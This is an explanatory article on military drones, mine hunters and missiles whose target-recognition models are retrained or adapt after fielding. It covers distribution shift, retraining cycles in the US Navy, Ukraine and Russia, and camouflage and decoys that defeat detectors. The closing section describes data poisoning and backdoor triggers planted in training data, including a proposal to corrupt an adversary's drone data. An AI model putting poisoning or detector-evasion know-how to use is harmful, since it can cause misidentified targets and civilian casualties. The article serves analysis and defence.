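# Weapons whose machine-learning models are retrained or adapt after fielding

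## What does it mean for a weapon's model to change after fielding?

Some drones, missiles and jammers carry a machine-learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. The model may detect, classify or track objects, steer the weapon, or choose a jamming signal. It is stored as a file that developers can replace after the weapon has reached the troops, sometimes within weeks. The weapon may then behave differently from the version that testers approved, even though its airframe and warhead are unchanged. A few weapons can also adjust parts of their own software in flight.

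Fielding a weapon is easily confused with activating it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for testing, exercises or experiments. Activation happens later, on each mission, when an operator switches the weapon on or launches it. A model can therefore change after fielding even if it never changes between launch and impact.

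### Training, weights and inference

Older weapons recognise targets using rules that a programmer wrote. In many air-defence systems, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the software triggers the weapon if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain trajectory. Nobody can write a comparable rule for how a truck looks from above, half in shadow, so for a small quadcopter that recognises vehicles with its camera, developers train a model instead.

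Training starts with a collection of images, say 50,000 aerial photographs, in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and attached a label such as "tank", "truck" or "car". The model itself is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers inside that chain, often several million of them, and at first they are more or less arbitrary, so the first outputs are useless. For each image the training program compares the model's scores with the human label and computes a penalty, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label: a truck that gets a "truck" score of 0.2 produces a loss of about 1.6, and one that gets 0.9 produces a loss of about 0.1. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

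w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where w is a weight, L is the average loss over a batch of images, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps the model scores most of the training images correctly and, if the images were varied enough, most new ones too.

No one writes down what a tank looks like. If most of the tanks in the training photographs stood on mud and most of the cars on asphalt, the model may identify tanks partly by the mud. The ICRC considers learned models much less predictable than hand-written rules because the developer does not know what the system has learned.

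Inference is the use of the finished model. During flight, the drone's processor runs the model on each camera frame with the weights held fixed. The model outputs boxes with labels and scores, such as "truck 0.81". Separate software compares each score with a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, this box appears on the operator's screen marked "truck". The drone can repeat this process many thousands of times without changing the weights, so its ability to recognise trucks does not improve during the flight, though it may collect hours of useful footage.

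### Frozen, retrained and adapting models

A frozen model keeps the same weights until the developer issues a new version and the responsible authority accepts it, which may take years or never happen. Every drone with the same release has identical weights, so a given camera frame produces the same scores at the front as it did in the test hangar.

Under periodic retraining, people change the model away from the weapon. In a drone fleet, for example, units send back video, analysts label the trucks that the drones missed, engineers retrain the model (usually starting from the old weights), someone tests the new version on images held back from training, and a technician loads it onto the fleet. The model stays fixed between updates, so watching a single flight would not reveal whether a drone's fleet is retrained or frozen. The two kinds of fleet differ in how soon the next version arrives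 and how much of the old test evidence still applies to the weapon by then.

During in-mission adaptation, software aboard the weapon sets the new values itself, though engineers decide beforehand which numbers it may change, how far, and in response to what signal. If a splinter chips one of the quadcopter's propellers, for example, an adaptive controller compares the turn it commanded with the turn the gyroscope measured, and drives the weakened motor harder until the two match. A recognition model could in principle also update its weights in flight, but it would need some signal that a label was wrong, and no analyst is aboard to supply one. After adapting, two drones that took off with identical software can end up with different software, and the only copy of the version that struck a target may have been destroyed when the warhead exploded.

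In-mission adaptation means that the model or its control settings change during a mission. The word "adapt" is often used for less than this. The ICRC calls a robot adaptable when it is given a destination and works out its own route from sensor data, though its program may never change. Likewise, a tracker following a truck round a bend updates its estimate of the truck's position in every frame, but that estimate is only data the program processes.

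One weapon can combine these arrangements. The quadcopter might carry a recognition model that engineers retrain every month and a flight controller that adapts within seconds, while the code that arms its warhead does not change for years.

Most weapons that press reports and manufacturers describe as "learning" are retrained periodically rather than adapting during a mission. The software that armies use is consistent with this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine, and a model can do both with weights that developers set on the ground. Some of the sharpest legal concern is about the rarer weapons that do adapt mid-mission. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns of weapons that their users cannot understand or predict, and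 gives the example of machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. Read strictly, that example covers adaptation during a mission but not a model that engineers replace between missions.

### What can change without new hardware

A software update can change a weapon's behaviour without changing its model's weights. For example, it can change the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which the system marks an object on the screen. A truck that scores 0.72 is marked when the threshold is 0.7 but not when it is 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

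A target library lists the things that the weapon may treat as targets, such as vehicle types for the quadcopter or radar signals for a weapon that hunts air defences. Its entries are what lawyers and campaigners call target profiles, such as the shape, infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British arms-control group Article 36, points out that operators rely on these profiles to understand what a system can do. Crews therefore need to know when an entry is added. In a learned model, much of the profile is in the weights, so retraining can change which images count as a tank even if the library entry still reads "tank".

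Control gains set how strongly the weapon corrects an error. If the target drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left by an amount equal to the gain times the drift. A higher gain makes the pursuit quicker, but if the gain is too high, the drone overshoots and swings from side to side.

The drone also runs ordinary code, the rules that programmers write by hand. One line might make the drone abandon an attack 20 seconds after it loses the radio link. Changing 20 to 60 involves no machine learning, but it triples the time the drone may continue an attack that nobody can call off.

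### When the surroundings change and the model does not

A weapon's accuracy can also change without an update. Suppose the quadcopter's model misses 5% of trucks in the open and 40% of trucks under camouflage nets. If one truck in ten has a net, the drone misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% of all trucks. If the enemy then covers six trucks in ten, the figure rises to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%, even though the model's weights have not changed. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained the model and the data it now receives. It is the usual reason a frozen model loses accuracy over time. Snow or a new camera lens can also cause it.

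Suppose the developers then retrain the model on footage of netted trucks, and the new version misses 8% of trucks in the open and 15% of those under nets. Given the enemy's new habits, it misses 12.2% overall, less than half the old model's rate. On the original mixture it would miss 8.7%, so anyone who compared the two versions on that mixture would see almost no difference, although they miss different trucks.

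Behavioural drift means any change over time in what a fielded system does, whichever of these causes produces it. Engineers can separate the causes by rerunning recorded video through the system. If an old frame gets a new score, something in the software has changed. If the old frames score as before but misses keep increasing, what is in front of the camera has changed.

The ICRC distinguishes between narrow predictability, which is knowledge of how a system works, and broad predictability, which is knowledge of what will happen when the system is activated in particular circumstances. A loitering weapon that always dives on one type of radar signal is highly predictable in the narrow sense, but its user does not know which radar it will hit, when it will strike, or whether civilians live nearby. Freezing a model preserves whatever narrow predictability testers have established, but it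 cannot provide broad predictability, which also depends on the surroundings.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

In US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense definition, a particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The quadcopter is therefore semi-autonomous if its operator sends it after the truck on the screen, and autonomous if it may attack any truck it finds in the valley.

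Whether a weapon learns is a separate question from whether it is autonomous. The US definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so an autonomous weapon and a non-autonomous one could have identical weights. Air-defence systems can be autonomous, but they generally run simple rule-based software, as the ICRC observes. Conversely, the Altius drones of the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call to engage or abort.

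Changing a weapon's model can cause harm even when an operator makes the final decision. A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find, identify and prioritise possible targets and bring them to the operator's attention. After retraining, the software may draw a box round a tractor that the old version ignored, so the operator chooses from a different set of possible targets.

### Perrow's two ideas

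Researchers who study accidents have long asked how far one changed part can upset the rest of a weapon. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, and that these systems share two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can interact in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately see or understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that parts depend on one another so closely that trouble spreads fast, leaving little slack or time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that people can understand a failure, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can always find a substitute teacher. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents,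 Normal*, Perrow recounts that operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 could easily have handled any of four failures alone, but together the four melted much of the reactor core. He lists weapon systems among those the theory applies to.

Changing a component after testing affects a weapon's interactive complexity, because testers and crews learned how the parts interact while one particular version was in place. Suppose the quadcopter's new model scores distant trucks higher than the old one did. Boxes now appear sooner, the code that ranks targets gets eight candidates instead of the two or three it was tuned to handle, and the drone begins its turn over a different stretch of ground. No part has failed, and the new model may be better by every measure its developers checked. Perrow wrote mainly about failures, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability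 Organizations*, add that accidents can also come from working components that interact in unsafe ways. They still find Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic, because engineers can often reach the same basic goals with simpler designs whose parts depend less on one another. For the quadcopter, that might mean a fixed limit, outside the model, on how many candidates can reach the ranking code at once.

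## Which fielded weapons are retrained, and how often?

Ukraine retrains the recognition models on some of its attack drones, and the US Navy retrains the models on its mine-hunting underwater vehicles. Russia appears to have retrained the models in its Lancet attack drone at least once. How often they do this is harder to establish, because governments and manufacturers mostly publish how quickly they can produce a new version. A navy that needs six days to retrain a model may still do so only twice a year.

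### The US Navy's mine hunters

The retraining cycle with the clearest public figures is for the Navy's uncrewed underwater vehicles, which search for sea mines rather than fire weapons. A recognition model picks out objects that could be mines. A model that works off one coast may do badly off another, and opponents change their mines and how they lay them. Since 2022 the Navy has been trying to replace these models faster through Project AMMO, a programme with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

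The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry for one of the tools, lists what the programme needed: a way to monitor models after deployment, get data off the vehicles, retrain quickly, and compile the result for particular hardware. With the usual labelling and testing steps filled in, one update runs roughly like this:

1. The vehicle searches a stretch of seabed and records what its sensors pick up.
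2. The crew gets the recordings off the vehicle. Radio barely travels through seawater, so large files generally have to wait until it surfaces.
3. Developers look for trouble. The tool from Arize AI, a software company, groups similar recordings together, so that forty odd-looking objects of the same shape stand out from thousands of ordinary rocks.
4. Analysts label the new examples.
5. Engineers retrain the model and test it on recordings that they kept out of the training data.
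6. Software compiles the model, which means translating it into instructions for the vehicle's own processor. This often involves rounding the weights to save memory, so a careful team tests the compiled version again.
7. The new model goes back to the vehicle. Latent AI, one of five companies in the project, says its software can deliver updates over the air.

Public figures cover all or much of the retraining cycle, not each step. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy used the new tools at an exercise in the fall of 2023 and cut the time for a model update by 97%, from six months to a few days (3% of six months is about five and a half days). Verdict, relaying a DIU statement, gives the same reduction and quotes a Navy commander, Eli Ford, as saying that the new models had trained against a wider range of threats.

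The companies' own figures differ. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* puts retraining at 6 days, down from 12 months, and deployment to the vehicles at another 6 days, down from 6 months. If deployment starts only when retraining ends, the total fell from 18 months to 12 days. But another version of the company's case study, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, gives two weeks for each stage, or up to four weeks in total. The government confirms that an update now takes days instead of months, but only the vendors give a breakdown by stage.

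All of these numbers measure how long one update takes. An exercise in 2023 cannot show how many updates the Navy has made since, although the Navy is clearly still interested. It turned to Domino again in spring 2026 for options against Iranian mines, and *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reported that speed was the core of the company's pitch.

The difference matters because the age of a fielded model depends on both numbers. Let d be the days needed to turn new recordings into a loaded model, and T the days between one update and the next. On the day of an update, the newest recordings behind the model are already d days old. Just before the next update they are d + T days old, so the average is

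average age = d + T/2

With a turnaround of 12 days and an update every 30 days, the newest training data is 27 days old on average. Halving the turnaround lowers that to 21 days, and halving the interval between updates lowers it to 19.5. When an update took 18 months, how often the Navy scheduled one mattered little. With a turnaround of days, the schedule matters at least as much as the turnaround, but the AMMO figures don't include it.

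Project Maven and Project Linchpin, two other American programmes often mentioned in discussions of retraining, are not weapons. Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses models to find objects in drone video and other imagery. Linchpin is the Army's shared pipeline for building, testing and updating models, so that each Army system does not need its own. A new Maven model changes which objects are marked on an analyst's screen, and therefore which ones may reach a target list, but it does not change the missile that someone later fires.

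### Ukraine's store of battlefield video

In 2022 a group of Ukrainian volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, labelled the Russian vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. The models lost much of their use when the Russian army withdrew from northern Ukraine and its columns stopped driving past the cameras, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The team had to turn to drone footage, where the angle, the resolution and the size of the vehicles keep changing. More care with the first models would not have prevented this distribution shift.

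Labelling takes more people than the ministry had, so volunteers and private companies did part of the work, under common rules on matters such as resolution and season. The Avengers also keep a separate validation set. For a given Russian tank, it includes different paint colours and images of the tank in camouflage, in bushes and under an anti-drone net. Each new model is tested on these images, which is a safeguard, but only against disguises that somebody has already filmed.

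The store now holds 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding more. The ministry says a detection system trained on this data handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but it gives no false-alarm rate. The system works on video arriving in DELTA, where people can check what it marks, rather than aboard an attack drone.

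Drone makers can use the same material through a platform called Avengers Labs. A company can ask for footage that matches its product, for example from a certain altitude and type of camera, and train its model inside the ministry's protected environment. The ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners* explains that the government opened this arrangement in March 2026 to foreign partners, who also train without direct access to the databases. Britain followed with an agreement in August. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, and that they cannot download the underlying data.

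A second collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it started with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, gathered by service members. The targets include the Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Developers use the data mainly for interceptor drones. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes firms using it to train models and to fine-tune existing ones with further training on new examples.

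Resilience Media describes the platform for foreign partners as offering continuously updated, near-real-time data. But Livingstone reports that the defence ministry delays releasing footage to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. That delay adds to d in the formula above. If the ministry held footage for a month, a company that retrained overnight would still be fielding a model trained on footage at least a month old.

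### What the drones actually carry

Many of Ukraine's drones do not recognise objects, so retraining on five million labelled frames would not improve them. The most common AI feature on its small attack quadcopters is last-mile targeting. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone keeps flying at it after jamming cuts the link. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the software to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The software follows a patch of the picture without identifying whether it shows a tank.

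The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells vision modules for about $70 that use a neural network to keep tracking a vehicle as it passes through shadow or behind trees. Its founder told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, a preliminary result that only the maker has reported. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, uses a pretrained model that distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other categories. CSIS's account of its maker includes no schedule for replacing that model.

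There is good evidence that developers retrain the models drones use to recognise targets. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers and found that engineers frequently retrain these models on new operational data to keep up with decoys and camouflage. They prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because these can run on cheap onboard chips and are quick to update. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that developers usually start from free, open-source models and often tailor the training data to one sector of the front or one type of drone. Its account draws on the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, so it is not independent confirmation.

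The most precise public description of how often these models are retrained is "frequently". Neither the ministry nor CSIS gives an interval in weeks or months. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the front-line innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks, but that cycle covers new radios and airframes as well as software, so it doesn't measure the time between versions of a recognition model.

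Zvook, a Ukrainian sensor network rather than a weapon, has a published figure for part of its retraining cycle. Its microphones listen for aircraft, drones and missiles across about 20,000 square kilometres of the country, and its model identifies the type of threat from the sound. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, CSIS reports. It then retrains the model and upgrades all the stations remotely, so the full cycle takes longer than a week. Updates have no regular interval because they depend on when Russia introduces something with a new sound.

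Remote upgrades suit equipment that stays in use, such as a microphone on a mast, better than an attack drone, which flies once. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. For the cheapest of them, a new machine-learning model probably reaches the front already installed in new drones, while units use up their old stock. If so, a commander may have drones with both the old and new versions for weeks after a release.

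How much harm a bad update can do also depends on how much the drone does alone. CSIS found that engagement decisions in Ukraine remained with people. But by June 2026 the ministry was describing strikes on Russian supply routes in which onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once an operator has flown the drone to a designated square on the map. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports this account. The ministry also says that models trained on Avengers data are commonly used in drones that enter an assigned area, detect a target and act on it according to the mission's logic. With drones like these, no pilot is watching to notice if a retrained model starts marking tractors as targets.

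### Helsing's HF-1 and HX-2

The German company Helsing supplies Ukraine with two attack drones, the HF-1 and the newer HX-2. In July 2025, Helsing said the HX-2 used the same software as the HF-1 and the company was continually revising that software as the HF-1 flew in Ukraine, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. Helsing did not give the interval between revisions, and "software" could mean the recognition model, the flight controls or both. If the two drones still share software, changes based on the slower HF-1's flights also affect the HX-2, which manoeuvres quite differently.

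In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant near Pokrovsk, said that the HF-1 gave poor results at first and that the manufacturer improved it in response to complaints. It has since hit more than half its targets in that area. This is independent evidence that the weapon's performance changed after fielding, but it does not show that retraining was the reason, since the company may also have fixed motors and radios. Helsing told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to the front, particularly to constantly changing jamming.

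Janes reported Helsing's sales chief, Simon Brünjes, as saying that Ukraine would not use the HX-2 drone's target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. When DW visited an HX-2 crew in 2026, the commander said that the drone could identify targets by itself and flew on autonomously once the pilot had confirmed its choice, but could not tell whether a target was already destroyed. If both accounts are right, the crew was using a function that Ukraine had meant to leave unused, and this change could have happened without any retraining.

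### Russian practice

Russian developers publish little about their models, and some of the best information comes from drones that Ukrainians have recovered and taken apart. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* compiles much of this information.

The Lancet, made by ZALA Aero, is the most likely case of retraining. CSIS concludes from a series of reported upgrades that the weapon's neural networks appear to have been trained further on larger and better datasets. The newer version reportedly aims at weak points on particular vehicles, including Western ones, which would require a great many images of each type. This is an inference by outside researchers, and the versions are undated. The company's own accounts also warrant caution. ZALA credited the Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage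 told CSIS that a human was probably steering at the end.

The Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, is far more common than the Lancet. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. An operator locks the Molniya on to a target, and its software follows a moving object that contrasts with the background. The software doesn't classify the object, so the Molniya has no target-recognition model to retrain.

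The V2U is the most autonomous of these drones, and CSIS considers it likely that Russia has used it in combat with no operator in control. It reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available object detector. Drones that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, while those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. Removing the modem leaves the enemy no communication link to jam, but it also prevents the attack version from sending back video before it explodes, so its developers learn little about what the model detected or got wrong. They would have to find training data elsewhere, perhaps from the reconnaissance version, which lands by parachute.

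The Russian company Kronshtadt has designed a product, Mushtra-E, for retraining drones' recognition models. Kronshtadt says it takes in a unit's drone footage, validates it, retrains the model and loads the new version, using only data from the customer's own aircraft. The company describes versions for permanent airbases, headquarters and tactical units in the field. If the field version works as described, two units flying the same type of drone could end up with different models within a few weeks. CSIS found no public confirmation that the company's operational drones use AI software, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

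### Retraining in flight

None of these weapons is publicly known to retrain its target recognition in flight. In every case with enough detail to judge, people collect the data and produce the new model on the ground. Some electronic-warfare systems learn during a mission, but they choose jamming signals rather than identify vehicles. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that flies with learned controllers, is a test aircraft, not a fielded weapon.

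The wording of some sources can suggest otherwise. Janes reported that Brünjes listed "self-learning" among the HX-2's abilities. Calibre Defence's longer account of Helsing's July 2025 presentation lists navigation without satellites, tracking in the final approach and target recognition, and describes continual revision of the software that Helsing supplies. "Self-learning" may therefore be a marketing term for ordinary retraining. CSIS, in its paper on Ukraine, also writes that machine learning lets a system learn from each operation, but adds that the technology in use at the time was limited to basic recognition and tracking.

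Hardware is another obstacle to training onboard a drone. Training needs far more computation and memory than inference, because adjusting the weights requires storing the intermediate results of each calculation. The Kyiv Independent found that the small computers a quadcopter can lift already limit what its models can do. If a drone will explode in twenty minutes, it makes more sense to use that capacity to find the target and leave the training to whoever receives its video.

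## How do frozen and retrained models fare against an enemy who adapts?

By June 2026, Russian troops in Ukraine were painting some of their trucks in bold zebra stripes, similar to the dazzle paint on First World War ships. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that the pattern could hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones, though experts expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Todd Humphreys, a researcher quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explained that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the images used to train the classifier. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the paint.

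A frozen model stays weak against stripes for as long as it is in service. Developers can repair the weakness by retraining the model, but they have to use footage of whatever the enemy chose to drive past the camera, which gives the enemy some influence over the next version.

The stripes may matter less than they appear to in photographs. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) points out that their effect depends on how good the drone's sensors and algorithms are, and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera. These accounts give no miss rate for striped trucks, so measurements have to come from controlled studies.

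### Distribution shift

Let x be what the sensor records, such as one frame of video, and let y be the correct label. The training examples come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. In the field, images and labels follow another distribution, Q(x, y). In these terms, distribution shift means that P and Q differ. If L(f(x), y) is the loss when the model f labels x and the right answer is y, then tests before release estimate the average loss under P,

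R_P = E_P[L(f(x), y)]

whereas the crews depend on R_Q, the same average under Q. Testing on images held back from the training collection does not reveal the difference, because those images also come from P.

The joint distribution is the product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of image is, and P(y | x) describes how likely such an image is to show a given object. A new season mostly changes P(x). Snow replaces green fields, but the correct label for a truck is the same in both settings. Replacing an ordinary camera with a thermal one has a similar effect. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and developers can usually recover much of the lost accuracy by labelling images from the new conditions and retraining.

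Camouflage changes how a truck looks. Training on new examples helps here too, but a net may also cover the turret or wheels that distinguish one vehicle from another. Even an ideal model may then make more mistakes than before, because the picture contains less information about which vehicle it shows.

Decoys are harder to deal with. Suppose an army has 20 missile launchers and sets out 60 inflatable copies that look identical to the drone's camera. An image that almost always showed a real launcher now shows one only a quarter of the time, so P(y | x) has changed, which is called concept shift. Retraining can lower the model's score for such images to about 0.25, which is accurate, but it cannot separate the 20 real launchers from the copies. That takes another sensor, or a person who knows where the decoys are.

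When an army captures and repairs an enemy tank, then drives it into battle, the correct label also changes from "hostile" to "friendly", even though the tank looks much the same. If the model outputs only the type of tank, its answer is still right. The mistake is in the rule that treats every tank of that type as an enemy, which retraining the model would not correct.

### How much accuracy a shift costs

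Models can lose accuracy with age even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four types of model on each of 32 datasets and found that quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models got worse gradually. Others worked well for a while and then failed abruptly, even where the data had changed only moderately. The study showed that a model can score well at release and later fail without warning, but its models predicted quantities rather than recognising vehicles, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about drones.

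More recent studies measure the loss on military images. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and places boxes tightly around them. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets or special camouflage that also works against thermal and other sensors. The score was lowest for foliage, at 54.1. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still plainly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A detector on a drone several hundred metres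 up may have more trouble finding the vehicles at all.

The same team then used a generative image editor to paint artificial camouflage onto the training photographs, and retrained the detector. Its score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, while its score on uncamouflaged vehicles stayed about the same. Retraining recovered a little under half the loss, even though the detector's training set still contained no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. But the developers had to know what kind of camouflage to imitate. The editor produced poor versions of the special camouflage, and the retrained detector did no better than the original detector against the real thing.

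For a drone sent to an unfamiliar place, training on real images from that place helps a lot. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared images from three drone datasets. It scored 63.3 on new images from those datasets, 50.8 on a fourth dataset with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed by drones only 5 to 20 metres up. Because some datasets are harder than others, the effect of an update is best measured on the same test images. Adding real infrared images from the two new datasets to the training data raised the score from 50.8 to 67.5 on the fourth dataset and from 25.6 to 52.3 on the fifth. The fifth dataset contributed only 1,028 training images, against more than 20,000 from the original three. Accuracy on the original datasets did not fall.

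Roughly a thousand relevant images doubled a detector's score, which is about the strongest measured evidence for updating models. However, the detector only had to find vehicles, not identify their type or whose they were.

There is also evidence from acoustic drone detection in Ukraine. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) reports tests of models for Zvook, the microphone network described earlier. The company's own model caught 94% of the small-drone clips in a set recorded in winter, but 60% of those recorded in spring at new locations in active combat zones. The winter set included recordings from field tests as well as combat, so the season was not the only difference. Further analysis suggested that the drones sounded much the same in both sets but the background noise differed.

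More training data did not necessarily help. The researchers trained one of their designs on 441 clips of small drones and again on 4,648. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed drones and false alarms, rose only from 77.9 to 78.6 on the spring recordings. Both training sets came from controlled tests away from the fighting, so the larger one mostly added examples of the same conditions. Retraining on a bigger archive of old footage may do equally little for a drone that encounters new camouflage.

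Better training methods improved results on the spring recordings without any training data from the spring front. The researchers changed how the model processed sound, mixed background noise into the training recordings and combined two models, which raised the F1 score to 82.2, from 69.1 for the company's model. TNO's artificial camouflage worked in a similar way. Both results weaken the case for constant updates somewhat, because developers can prepare a model for some shifts before they freeze it.

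That preparation still needs suitable data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested free detectors pretrained on civilian images, using 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames included snow, rain and vehicles partly hidden by trees. The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30%, even though it only had to distinguish people from vehicles. For Ukrainian developers who start from such models, the first round of training on military images probably matters more than any later update.

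### Why a frozen model is a fixed target

Snow can defeat a classifier only by chance, but an enemy can try one disguise after another and keep whichever works. A disguise that defeats one drone will usually defeat every drone running the same release until the developers replace the model.

Such a disguise can be very cheap. In the fall of 2023, observers saw that Russia had begun laying tyres on the wings of its bombers at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes US Central Command's technology chief, Moore, as saying that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. Moore did not say how often the tyres had caused a real missile to miss.

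The enemy can also experiment in private. A drone that lands without exploding may contain an intact copy of the model and the processor to run it. Engineers can run the model on photographs of trucks in twenty paint schemes and see which scheme gets the lowest scores, without risking any trucks. That scheme stays useful for years if the model is frozen, but may soon be out of date if the model is retrained every month, although some weaknesses probably carry over from the old weights.

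A simple calculation shows how much speed matters. Suppose the enemy needs a days to find a disguise that works against a new model, and the developers then need r days to notice it, collect examples and load a new version. If this goes on for many rounds, a working disguise is in use for a fraction of the time equal to

r / (a + r)

Suppose a is 30 days. If r is 180 days, roughly how long an update once took for the Navy's mine hunters, the fraction is 86%. If r is 12 days, it is 29%. For a model that is never updated, the fraction approaches 100% as its time in service grows.

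The formula also shows that retraining helps less against an enemy who adapts quickly. If the Russians have the next three patterns ready and can repaint within 5 days, then even a 12-day update leaves a working disguise in use 71% of the time. Paint is cheaper than thousands of labelled images, so the enemy may well stay ahead. Developers do better if each update covers a whole family of disguises, for example by training on many artificial patterns at once. Disguises also cause problems for the enemy. Zebra stripes make a truck easy for a human pilot to spot, and crews have to remove hundreds of tyres from a bomber before it can fly.

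### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that trains a model so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Some attacks lower the model's overall accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then gives the wrong answer. A frozen model is exposed to poisoning while its developers assemble the original training set, whereas a model they retrain monthly is exposed again every month.

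Military lawyers already discuss data poisoning as a weapon. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published in Articles of War by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States could secretly corrupt an adversary's training data so that, for instance, its drones misidentify American vehicles. It does not claim that any military has succeeded in doing this.

An enemy can influence battlefield data without breaking into a database. Russian commanders choose which vehicles Ukrainian cameras can film, where, and under what covers. If analysts label decoys as real launchers, the next version of the model will give decoys high scores, even though the footage is authentic and every computer is secure. Whether this does serious harm depends on how much of the training data is corrupted.

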